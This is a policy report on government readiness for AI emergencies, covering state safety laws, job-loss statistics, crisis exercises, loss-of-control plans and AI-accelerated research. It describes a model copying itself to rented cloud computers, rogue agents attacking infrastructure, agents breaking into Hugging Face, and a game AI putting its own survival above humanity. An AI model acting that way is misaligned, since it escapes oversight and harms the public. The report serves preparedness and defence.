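California's SB 53 is the oldest of the state laws. It applies in full to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model with over 10^26 arithmetic operations, ten times the threshold in the EU AI Act. Since January 1, 2026, these companies have had to publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must also report certain incidents to the state and may not punish employees who warn the authorities about a catastrophic danger.

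The most important duty for detecting rapid progress covers models the public has never seen. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The federal government has no equivalent legal right to such summaries. Reports three months apart are slow when capabilities double every four months, but they give a public authority some regular view of what happens inside the companies.

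California can fine a company up to $1 million for a violation, which is small for a frontier developer and far below the EU's maximum. The law also gives the state no power to hold back a model, even if the company's own report describes serious risks. The emergency office that receives the reports was set up to handle earthquakes and wildfires, so it would need outside experts to judge a developer's claims. From January 2027, the state must publish a yearly summary of the incident reports without identifying the companies.

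New York's RAISE Act, whose main duties begin on January 1, 2027, adds an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee frontier developers and sets a higher maximum fine of $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois has also adopted a safety law.

State laws can have national effects, because a company cannot easily publish one safety framework for California and follow another in Texas. But in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and Congress could override them entirely by passing a federal law. If Congress replaced them with a weak national standard, the country could end up with less protection than it has now.

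Wiblin wants California to take bigger steps immediately, as a stopgap until Congress can act. A state can pass a law faster than a divided federal government, and most frontier developers have their headquarters in California. But the state has no intelligence agencies to find out what foreign developers are doing, and it cannot control exports or negotiate a treaty with China.

### Readiness for rapid job losses

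A fast advance in AI could also put many people out of work quickly, though the models' poor results on messy real-world tasks are a reason to doubt that this is imminent. To respond early, a government would need statistics that show job losses quickly, break them down by occupation, and give some indication of the cause. American statistics are good at showing job losses quickly but poor at showing which occupations are affected and why.

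| Source | What it would show | Usual delay |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly claims for unemployment benefits | People who have just lost a job and applied for help | About 5 days |
| Monthly jobs report | Employment by industry, and unemployment by age and occupation | About 3 weeks |
| Job openings and labour turnover survey | Vacancies, hiring and layoffs | About 5 weeks |
| Quarterly census from employers' tax records | A nearly complete count of jobs by industry and county | About 5 months |
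| Yearly survey of occupations | Jobs and pay in hundreds of detailed occupations | About 11 months |

Weekly unemployment benefit claims would reveal a sudden wave of layoffs almost at once. They would largely miss companies that stop hiring, because graduates who have never had a job usually cannot claim. The monthly jobs report does include people looking for their first job, but it relies on a survey of about 60,000 households, too few to reveal much about a single occupation such as translators or junior programmers.

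The yearly occupational survey is detailed enough, but it combines three years of responses, so a sharp fall would appear late and look smaller than it was. A government relying on it could take two years to see clearly that an occupation was collapsing.

None of these sources records why a job disappeared. Federal law requires large employers to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs, but not to say whether AI was a reason. In 2025 Hawley and the Democratic senator Mark Warner proposed a bill that would make large companies report to the Labor Department any layoffs caused by AI. Such reports would help, although a company can often choose whether to blame AI or a weak economy, and may give the explanation its investors prefer.

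Federal plans for using this information are limited. The AI Action Plan called for a research hub at the Labor Department to study AI's effects on work and prepare for several scenarios, and for money to retrain people who lose their jobs. The Super Intelligence Force has left economic effects to the same department. Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind* quotes Clayton's task as developing "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats" and calls it a fine starting place. The government has apparently not published a plan specifying how many job losses would trigger a response or what the response would be.

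Unemployment insurance would help automatically, but most states pay it for no more than 26 weeks. Extra weeks depend on a state's overall unemployment rate, which could stay low while a few occupations shrank quickly. Retraining takes months, and it is hard to know what to retrain people for if AI keeps improving.

The pandemic showed why such plans need testing in advance. In March 2020 Congress wanted to replace the wages of people who had lost their jobs, but many states' computers were too outdated to calculate a different supplement for each person. Congress settled on a flat $600 a week instead. This gave many people more than they had earned at work, and some still waited weeks for the money. Updating those systems and deciding now what would trigger extra help would be useful in any recession, whether or not AI causes it.

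## Emergency plans and exercises in Britain, China and the United States

In 2020 Congress had to design its help for the unemployed during the pandemic. Governments write emergency plans to avoid this, and they have two main ways of choosing what to plan for. Most rank risks by likelihood and impact and prepare for those at the top. In the alternative, capability-based planning, planners consider many different emergencies and work out what the government would have to be able to do in each. Defence planners have worked this way since the early 2000s, and *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to AI.

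### Why AI is hard to rank

Planners usually rank disasters by multiplying the chance that each happens in a given year by the harm it would do. This works fairly well for floods, because engineers have long records of river levels. There is no such record for AI disasters, and experts' forecasts about AI differ by orders of magnitude. Suppose, for illustration, that a disaster would cost £100 billion and that experts put its yearly chance anywhere between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000. The expected harm would then be between £1 billion and £1 million a year, so the disaster could belong near the top of the list or near the bottom.

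Britain ranks risks in its National Security Risk Assessment, the basis for the public National Risk Register. The assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and any risk that officials consider less likely than once in 100,000 years. Some forecasts put the likelihood of an AI catastrophe well above that threshold, but officials have to settle on a likelihood before they can apply the threshold, and experts can't agree on one.

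The two-year horizon is probably the more serious problem. AI can advance a long way in that time, since METR's time horizon would grow 64-fold in two years if it doubled every four months. Two years also gives a government little time to build anything. GCHQ's AI-powered cyber defence may take five years, so if the agency had waited to start until the danger was two years away, it would have finished three years late.

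The government also classes AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-running pressure that makes other dangers worse, rather than an acute risk, which begins on a particular day. That classification is reasonable for disinformation or job losses but poorly suited to a three-day attack by AI agents.

Ranking risks can also lead a government to prepare well for the wrong version of an emergency. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the pandemic that came was COVID-19, which people could spread without feeling ill. Isolating the sick was therefore not enough, and Britain needed mass testing and contact tracing on a scale its influenza planners had not prepared for. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that this mismatch made the response ineffective. That is a little harsh, because hospitals did use protective equipment from the influenza stockpile. The equipment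 helped because it works against many diseases, which is a reason to plan by capability.

### How the pilot worked

Mengesha and colleagues began with four kinds of AI emergency: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each kind they chose three yes-or-no questions, which they call binary axes. For cyberattacks, they asked whether someone intended the harm, whether only a few actors had the dangerous capability, and whether the AI acted without human approval. Each set of questions has eight possible combinations of answers, and the researchers looked for a published scenario to fit each combination. If several fitted, they chose the most severe.

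The axes are meant to keep planners from considering only the scenarios already on their minds. The US government made that mistake in the mid-2000s, when it derived a national list of emergency capabilities from 15 scenarios, 12 of them about terrorism. Planners can still be biased in choosing the axes, but readers can see that choice and dispute it.

The researchers then listed 65 capabilities. Each pairs an action with a target, such as "contain" with "deployment", which means cutting off a model already in use. They judged a capability against a scenario on five criteria.

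| Criterion | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable | Does the scenario create a need for this? | Yes or no |
| Deployable | Could a competent government do it in time without special preparation? | Yes or no |
| Necessary | Would the response fail without it? | Yes or no |
| Effectiveness | How much would it change the outcome? | 1 to 3 |
| Externalities | How much damage would the measure itself do? | 1 to 3 |

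The yes-or-no criteria determine whether the raters fill in the rest, which they leave blank if a capability doesn't apply to a scenario. The two scales are deliberately coarse because a handful of raters can agree more reliably on "major" or "negligible" than on a score of 63 out of 100.

A government can then choose a decision rule and count the scenarios in which each capability meets it. A cautious government might want "no-regret" capabilities, which apply, are at least partly effective and do no severe damage. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a capability applies in 24 of 28 scenarios, is at least partly effective in 20 of those, and would do severe damage in 5 of the 20. It meets the rule in 15 of 28 scenarios, or 54%. Another government might use the same ratings to count only the capabilities that would change the course of the crisis, or only those it needs in the worst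 cases.

### A model that copies itself

One example in the paper is an unreleased model that copies itself to computers rented from a cloud company. Planners can work out what responding to such an event would require without knowing how likely the event is.

The developer has the best chance of noticing a model's escape, because the model's weights make a very large file, and moving it leaves traces on the network. But OpenAI took nine days to discover its agents' attack on Hugging Face, partly because it had not switched on the right monitors. The cloud company would see a paying customer running a heavy AI workload, which is normal for its business. If a government heard of the escape, it would most likely be from the developer or the cloud company.

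Someone must then take charge of the response. In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre has expertise in intrusions and AISI in AI models, but Mengesha and colleagues found no body responsible for working out, across departments, what an AI emergency would require. In the United States, the Super Intelligence Force has assigned reporting and response to a committee that is still working out how developers should warn the government.

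The hardest question is who may order a shutdown. The developer can switch off its own copy of the model but not one on somebody else's machines. The cloud company hosting that copy can close the account running it, and probably would if the developer called and proved its identity. If the company refused, or wanted legal protection first, a minister would need the power to compel it. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act of 2004 lets ministers make temporary emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage and existing law is inadequate. Lawyers would have to decide quickly whether an escaped model that had not yet hurt anyone met that test. British regulations would also have little force if the rented computers were in Virginia.

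### What the pilot found, and how much it is worth

The researchers judged that all but one of the capabilities they rated needed advance preparation. They also estimated the gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise. It was largest for loss of control, at 62%, and was 57% for concentration of power, 38% for biological attacks and 36% for cyberattacks. The difference makes sense because governments already have public health agencies and cyber-defence teams, but no ministry has ever had to regain control of an AI model.

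Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 rated capabilities at once. The researchers infer that a government with most of these capabilities may be no better prepared than one with none. If a government had an independent 95% chance of succeeding at each of the 12, it would succeed at all of them only 54% of the time.

That inference depends heavily on the "necessary" gate. Answering yes means that the response fails without the capability, so a shutdown that reaches nine out of ten cloud companies has to count as either a success or a failure, even though in a real emergency it might give responders an extra week. The calculation is still a useful warning to a government that is reassured by having completed most of its checklist.

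Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under nearly every decision rule, so a government could start on these inexpensive measures before deciding how much risk to accept. This result is partly to be expected, since almost any emergency needs coordination and few need officials to cut off a particular type of hardware. But coordination rarely ends a crisis by itself. When only capabilities that would turn the crisis around were counted, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, while cutting off deployed models ranked first with 32%.

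The numbers are illustrative, as Mengesha and colleagues stress. They rated 13 of the 65 capabilities themselves, none more than twice, without a panel of outside experts. They assumed a generally competent government, and a real one may do worse. They also give inconsistent counts of the scenarios in their library, 28 in one place and 29 in another.

A deeper objection is that the method still depends partly on prediction. It counts every scenario equally, so a far-fetched one matters as much as a likely one, and adding five more loss-of-control scenarios to the library makes loss of control look more important. The researchers acknowledge this, but reply that weighting the scenarios by likelihood would bring back the estimates they are trying to avoid. A reasonable compromise would be to leave out the weights when deciding what to prepare for, and use rough likelihoods when deciding how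 much to spend. The ratings alone can't determine spending, because they don't include costs.

### Britain has both halves of the method

The British government already does something similar for other emergencies. Its National Capabilities Assessment tests what the state can do in a crisis, whatever the cause. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the 2026 assessment covered all 23 of the government's response capabilities, and for the first time officials had a red team challenge the results by looking for flaws. The Cabinet Office led the work with support from the Government Office for Science.

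In June 2026, the Government Office for Science also published *AI Scenarios 2030*, which describes five ways the world might look by the end of the decade. They range from "Slow Burn", in which AI advances gradually, to "Take-off". The scenarios are meant to help policymakers think about the future of AI, but don't specify what the government would need to be able to do in each.

Britain therefore has a process for testing its capabilities and a set of AI scenarios, but nobody is responsible for combining them. Mengesha and colleagues made a rough start by checking their own scenarios against the five worlds. Every scenario could happen in at least two of them, although "Slow Burn" ruled out most. If that finding is right, officials can't dismiss the scenarios as outside the futures their government considers possible. Using the scenarios in the next capabilities assessment would need no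 new law and very little money.

### How China has written AI into its emergency system

China built its present emergency-management system in the early 2000s under the slogan "One Plan, Three Systems", meaning emergency plans and the institutions, procedures and laws for carrying them out. The Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases: preventing and preparing for emergencies, watching for early signs of them, responding and rescuing people, and rebuilding. Officials follow the same sequence for earthquakes, industrial accidents and epidemics.

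*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI became part of China's emergency planning in 2025. In February, the new National Emergency Response Plan listed AI security incidents among the dangers to monitor and prevent, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In April, Xi Jinping told a study session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that China should set up technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response for AI. In September, the standards committee TC260 issued emergency guidelines for companies that provide generative AI. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend automated monitoring of models' inputs and outputs.

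Chinese planners treat AI as a possible acute emergency, but Britain's risk register does not classify it as one. Since 2023, Chinese regulators have also required companies to register their generative AI model and pass a security assessment before offering the public a service that could influence opinion. Congress has never given American regulators the power to impose such requirements.

China's official system is weaker on the dangers that worry frontier researchers most. The assessments mainly check whether a model's output respects "core socialist values", avoids discrimination and is reliable. TC260's separate safety framework lists loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction as risks, but neither the framework nor the emergency guidelines are legally binding.

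Chinese regulators faced a small real-world test in early 2026, when the open-source AI agent OpenClaw spread quickly through technology companies and local governments. The national computer emergency team warned that it could misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important business data. Central regulators soon restricted its use at government agencies and state-owned companies. The state already controls these organisations, and it would be much harder to stop a private developer's model or one running on thousands of personal computers.

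Zhang and colleagues propose measures that go well beyond official policy. They want China to require tests for catastrophic risks and to make every frontier developer keep a safety framework with capability thresholds, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. They also suggest that cloud companies and the authorities watch for models copying themselves, and that companies and agencies hold regular exercises based on past incidents and near misses. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI have published a similar voluntary framework, with "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that a model must not cross.

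Voluntary adoption has been slow. Three Chinese companies promised in Seoul in 2024 to publish safety frameworks, but none had done so when Zhang and colleagues wrote. Concordia AI found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations. A legal requirement would probably lead more companies to publish, though the Astra case suggests that a framework's strength depends on the people who judge whether the safeguards are good enough.

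Zhang and colleagues say they are more interested in prevention than in emergency response. Prevention deserves priority, but developers' thresholds belong to the two early phases of the Chinese system. They don't specify what a provincial official should do once a model is out of control.

### What American officials did in a simulated attack

Exercises are a way to find out what officials would do. RAND, an American research organisation, runs a series of them in which players act as the president's most senior national security advisers. Each lasts two hours, needs no preparation, and is set 12 to 18 months in the future. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, which began in spring 2025.

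The players learn that a huge cyberattack has hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, and that 26 people have died in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. The second half is set a week later. Investigators have traced the attack to AI agents that no one controls. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories, and they don't communicate.

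In every run, players most wanted to know who was behind the attack, because the answer would change their response. If it was China, they would prepare for a conflict over Taiwan. If it was rogue AI agents, they would need China's help to lock down networks before the agents spread further. Doing both in the same week would be very hard. Players found some measures that made sense either way, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

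A year later, the attack on Hugging Face presented the same problem on a small scale. OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible only four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in. The delay wasn't dangerous in this case, but suspecting the wrong country for that long during a military crisis could be disastrous.

Players also wanted to switch off the machines most at risk and leave the others running, but they didn't know which machines were most at risk, whether the government could order a shutdown, or how to reach the manufacturers, some of which were abroad. Some players suggested building physical shutdown switches into robots and vehicles, which raised worries about security and civil rights. Players concluded that the United States had no plan for responding to such an attack and lacked the capabilities to carry out such a plan.

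The make-up of the groups affects how much weight these findings can bear.

| Run | Current or former US officials | RAND and other analysts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 |
| 3 | 1 | 11 |
| 4 | 11 | 0 |
| Total | 17 | 33 |

Two-thirds of the players were analysts, and most of those in the third run were junior. Only the fourth run resembled a meeting of people who had done such jobs. But players raised attribution and targeted shutdown in all four runs, so the analysts' concerns were fairly similar to the officials'.

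RAND has used the same format for other emergencies. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) report in *Infinite Potential* on ten exercises with 119 participants, in which the accidental release of an AI-generated virus causes a pandemic. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report in *Infinite Potential* that players' advice in an exercise called Two Moonshots depended on how much time they thought they had. That is a good reason to agree on forecasts, or at least on ranges, before a crisis. Otherwise, advisers may argue about policy when they really disagree about how much time they have.

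### European officials and a national champion

AISI helped take the method to continental Europe. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes sessions that RAND Europe ran in Germany, the Netherlands and France with AISI and the Canadian research institute Mila. In each country, fifteen to twenty senior officials played cabinet ministers.

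In this game, the AI did what people told it to. Criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model from a company that the government had publicly backed and funded, for large-scale cyberattacks. To act against the company, the government would have had to admit a mistake and damage a strategic asset. Later, another developer released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, and the government lost whatever leverage it had.

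Officials in the game spent much of their time debating whether the attacks were a national crisis, because no one had agreed beforehand on what separates an emergency from an ordinary security problem. Services Australia had the same trouble when it rated the Medicare break-in as low impact and did not inform the prime minister's office for days. Officials in the game also had to rely on the developer's account of how dangerous its model was. The officials wanted thresholds agreed in advance, their own experts to evaluate models, and a review of how exposed their critical systems were.

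Canada held a comparable exercise in spring 2025, when the Privy Council Office, the department that supports the prime minister, co-hosted a full day of scenario work. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*, which grew out of that day, presents preliminary findings but recommends that governments begin assessing the most difficult scenarios immediately.

### Congress against an AI-played Beijing

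On July 21, 2026, the day OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, members of two U.S. House committees played a war game at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026) reports that congressional staff also took part. The opponent was an AI agent trained on Chinese military doctrine and records of more than 150 Chinese cyber operations.

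CSIS's *Red Kraken*, named after the agent, sets the game in the summer of 2027, when Chinese forces are effectively quarantining Taiwan. Each side spread a limited number of tokens over ten targets. Five were traditional, such as ports and freight rail, and five involved newer weaknesses, such as the software that schedules cargo. A side won a target by placing three more tokens on it than the other side.

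The agent first attacked ports on the West Coast, disrupting them for three to five days. When the Americans strengthened the main transport hubs, it kept attacking ports and also began attacking the commercial software that connects shippers, terminals and the military. By the last round, it was tampering with the data that companies use to forecast demand and schedule cargo. It was trying to gain time while American forces mobilised, so it did not need to destroy anything.

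The rules probably made some of this inevitable. Suppose each side had 40 tokens and the Americans put four on each of the ten targets. An attacker who moved second would need seven tokens to win a target, so it could take five. A single game can't show how well a trained agent can imitate Beijing, because nobody knows what Beijing would have done, although CSIS concludes that this game did show it. The exercise is better evidence that lawmakers tend to think of ports before the software that runs them.

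### Games about the race to advanced AI

Other exercises cover years of AI development instead of one crisis. The best known comes from *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo's nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, published in April 2025. *AI 2027* forecasts that AI systems will speed up their own improvement and become superhuman by the end of 2027. The nonprofit runs the exercise for other organisations or lets them run it themselves.

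Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes a session with about a dozen people. One played the US president, another the president's chief of staff, and another the entire AI safety community. Each half-hour round represented a few months, and the AI became more capable at the pace of the forecast. Adler played the AI, and a dice roll decided its values. The AI was not evil, but it would put its own survival above the good of humanity if it had to choose.

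The dice are a sensible way to handle a question nobody knows the answer to, and they force the other players to make decisions about an AI they can't fully trust. But the pace of progress is an assumption of the game, so the game can't provide evidence for it. Adler also admits that his plans were probably worse than anything a real superintelligence would come up with, so a human victory in the game is only weak reassurance.

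In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game that academics have been developing since 2019, players use cards and dice as they compete to build advanced AI. The games show that informed people who understand the danger will still race when they expect their rivals to. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) goes further and presents six years of these games as confirming fears that runaway competition will lead to the reckless adoption of unsafe technology. That claim is too strong, because the designers decided what players could win and what they would lose by cooperating, and both affect how often players race.

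### What games can and cannot show

RAND's researchers make only modest claims for their games. They use them to find out which questions matter in a problem that nobody understands well yet, and games are most reliable for that purpose. If a former deputy secretary asks during a game for a list of systems to unplug and no such list exists, that is a real gap, even if the scenario that revealed it is implausible.

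Games are much weaker evidence about what would happen. Smith and colleagues chose players partly for their interest in AI and partly on the recommendation of other experts, so few of them may have been sceptics. The scenario presented the danger as real, whereas an actual president would also hear from advisers who thought it was a false alarm. Players who shut down half the country's power grid don't have to deal with voters, lawsuits or hospitals running on emergency generators. RAND's own analysts also decided which parts of the discussion were important.

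None of these exercises rehearsed an existing plan with the people who would be on duty. A two-hour conversation can't uncover the practical obstacles that a rehearsal would, and RAND's players had no plan to rehearse. For the United States, the exercises are mostly evidence of what a plan would have to contain.

### Plans for a loss of control

Several researchers have begun to write such a plan. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, summarises the early work, including two RAND papers from 2025. Somani and colleagues describe how organisations should prepare and coordinate, while Boudreaux and colleagues argue for planning now and outline the institutions it would need. The evaluation group Apollo Research has produced a more specific playbook.

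Gruetzemacher separates accidents from deliberate resistance by an AI. An accident might involve many AI agents whose reactions to one another spiral faster than people can follow. It stops once something disconnects the agents, so he proposes automatic circuit-breakers, like those that halt trading on a stock exchange when prices crash. An AI that deliberately resists people will adapt to whatever they do. He proposes countering it with measures that officials authorise and escalate step by step.

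| Severity | Accident | AI that resists control |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Automatic kill switches and points where a person must approve | Closer monitoring and isolation of particular systems |
| Middle | Emergency shutdowns by regulators and separation of national networks | Cutting off networks and computing power, with other countries' help |
| Highest | Shutdowns across several countries | Switching off power and production, despite catastrophic damage |

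After stopping the AI from operating, officials also have to remove the threat before they turn anything back on, because a hidden copy could start the emergency again. In the self-copying example, closing the cloud account would contain the model, but the government would still have to find out whether the model had copied itself elsewhere.

The most extreme measures may be worse than many of the dangers they are meant to stop. Gruetzemacher accepts that losing electricity could threaten billions of lives, and therefore wants governments to invest in food supplies, medicines and backup power. Leaders are more likely to authorise a shutdown if they know the country can survive it. These investments would also help after a storm or an ordinary cyberattack, so a government could justify them without believing in rogue AI. Circuit-breakers are even easier to justify, because a company or grid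 operator can install them now and reset them after a false alarm.

Any of these measures would depend on people in companies and governments who already know and trust one another. In a March 2026 report that Mengesha and colleagues cite, the London think tank Chatham House reviewed the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 and COVID-19. In all three, the networks for responding formed during the crisis, when delays did the most harm. The pattern recurred in Australia with the Medicare break-in, when the security chief at Services Australia had not contacted the country's new AI Safety Institute.

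Mengesha and colleagues would start by naming a lead institution for each kind of AI crisis and checking which contacts already exist with developers, cloud companies and allied regulators. Both steps require few resources, and governments could share the scenarios with allies because they contain no secret intelligence. Mengesha and colleagues would also set dates and warning signs for revising the list of scenarios. The American planning scenarios of the mid-2000s had no such provision for revision, and they continued to shape the national list of capabilities long after the threats had changed.

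## Preparing for AI that speeds up AI research

Emergency plans would go out of date much sooner if AI systems took over the research that improves AI. The statistician I. J. Good described this possibility in 1965 and called it an "intelligence explosion". Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the process can repeat, with each AI system creating the next. AI might then advance too fast for safety research to keep up, for companies to deliberate, or for society to respond.

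Chan, Winter and 20 other researchers argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that governments should urgently prepare for AI that speeds up AI research. The group includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, whose companies the proposals would affect. They focus on software improvements because a developer can put a better model to work on research almost immediately, while better chips usually take years to design and manufacture.

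### The feedback loop

The loop starts when AI systems become good enough to add to a company's research staff. OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the pieces of text that models process) a day. In a test of AI research skills, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. If that represents one person's working day, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a factor of ten either way, or 2 million to 200 million researchers. The estimate assumes that a model as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's models.

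Progress doesn't rise in proportion to the number of researchers, because they duplicate one another's work and the easiest discoveries come first. The quantity r, called the returns to research effort, accounts for both effects. It is roughly the number of times software quality doubles when total research effort doubles. If r is below 1, each improvement adds too little research labour to keep up the pace, and progress slows. At exactly 1 the pace stays the same, and above 1 it accelerates.

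Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from the history of three subfields of AI research and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues use those results to calculate how quickly progress could accelerate.

### How the pace could rise tenfold

In their model, A is the quality of the software and E is the amount of research labour:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent λ describes how much extra labour helps, and β describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The researchers assume that if AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). This rate rises over time if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is above 1.

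Averaged over the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, a difference of 0.39. Each time A doubles, the pace therefore increases by a factor of 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76% as long. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, based on how fast better software has been reducing the computing power needed to train a model. The second takes about 3.4 months and the third about 2.6. Reaching ten times the original pace requires about 8.5 doublings, which the researchers round up to nine:

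4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

After about a year and a half, then, AI would make a year's worth of progress at today's pace in about five weeks.

The result is sensitive to r. If β stays at 1.01, the same method gives about two and a half years for an r of 1.2 and about nine months for an r of 1.9. The true value of r could also lie outside that range. Ho and Whitfill's three 90% credible intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21, and the first two include values below 1, at which progress would fade.

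The most important assumption is that AI can do all of the research. It can't yet, and the 17 months begin only when it can. The calculation also assumes that nothing else slows progress, but researchers need computing power to test their ideas. An explosion driven by software alone may be impossible if useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Training a frontier model can take three months or more, which is hard to reconcile with a year's progress every five weeks. Developers could keep improving an existing model instead of training a new one, though nobody knows how much progress that would allow.

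Ho and Whitfill's data also come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from hardware, which would make the estimate of r too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after an AI system's main training, which would make r too low. Economists have tested this kind of model only on growth of a few per cent a year. Taken literally, it also predicts infinite progress in a finite time.

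The calculation is a good reason to take an intelligence explosion seriously, but it's too fragile for a ministry to use as a timetable.

### How much research AI already does

Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026, with only high-level human supervision, up from about 1% in March. The company used its own models to rate the work, so the figure is hard for outsiders to check.

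OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October, AI agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded in 79% of attempts to monitor a training run, but only 25% of attempts to write the code that runs finished models. OpenAI concludes that people remain a core part of its research.

These results are consistent with Naam's estimate that OpenAI's models reach 80% success only on real tasks of about 16 minutes. A model can finish nearly half of its three-hour tasks and still fail one in five short ones, and somebody has to find and fix the failures. Even so, the success rate on the longer tasks doubled in seven months. Chan and colleagues, citing the economist Tom Cunningham and others, judge that AI has not yet raised productivity enough to start an explosion but is probably getting close.

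METR's investigation at Anthropic provides the best outside evidence that AI is already speeding up research. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare how quickly scores rose before and after October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they rose 1.9 times as fast afterwards, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had earlier estimated 1.7, but METR also had scores for new, unreleased models. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

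Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. This could mean Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, relays Ord's separate objection that Anthropic trained Mythos in a much larger run than its earlier models, and that larger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for this, Ord also gets about 1.4.

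The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the test scores were only the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic let it publish, and not the main part. He may be right, but outsiders can't judge the unpublished evidence. Some of the published evidence is weak. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers little weight because making individual employees faster doesn't speed up the company by the same amount.

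A faster pace also doesn't show that an explosion will follow. In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026), one of Chan's co-authors, now expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he had thought. But he is only moderately more inclined to expect an explosion afterwards, and considers one "far from inevitable". A doubled pace rules out the view that a shortage of computing power would prevent any large speed-up, but the shortage could still become a problem later.

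The AI Futures Project changed its forecast more sharply. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now all think that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. Kokotajlo, one of the group, had told senators in September that full automation had a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. The group published the update quickly and warned of possible modelling errors. Still, if people who study the subject full-time have to revise their forecasts this much within weeks, governments can't expect much warning from forecasts alone.

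### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches it when AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress. In its August risk report, the company said that progress had sped up by "less than a factor of 2". METR analysed the company's private data and got a factor of 1.97.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR had warned in May that Anthropic's previous report relied too heavily on a small staff survey. It had also criticised the company for overlooking how much research could accelerate before AI automated all of it.

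Anthropic changed its position within days of METR's November report. On November 9, it wrote in the safety report for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model had probably not met the threshold. The next day, it declared in a stock-market filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), that the company had met it. Anthropic based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress.

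Basing the decision on future models was sensible, because a company that waits for proof will start its safeguards late. But if METR's suspicion about the July models is right, Anthropic recognised the change almost four months late. Its policy calls for security that can stop the best-resourced hackers, and for monitoring of its own AI development. According to Rodriguez, the filing said only that Anthropic was evaluating the implications.

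OpenAI would react later still if it relied on the part of its Critical threshold that requires several months of progress at five times the 2024 pace. Chan and colleagues calculate that the pace would rise from five to ten times its starting level in less than two months. The comparison is rough because they start from today's pace, not the 2024 pace, but an explosion could be well under way before OpenAI had several months of evidence. OpenAI's other test, whether a model is a superhuman research scientist, might give an earlier warning.

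### What regulators don't see

Chan and colleagues want governments to start by finding out what is happening inside the companies. Developers use their best models internally first, but most laws on frontier AI focus on models that customers can use, a gap Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper examined in a January 2026 paper. Chan and colleagues cite that paper among other work and conclude that existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover the use of AI in AI research or don't specify what companies must measure.

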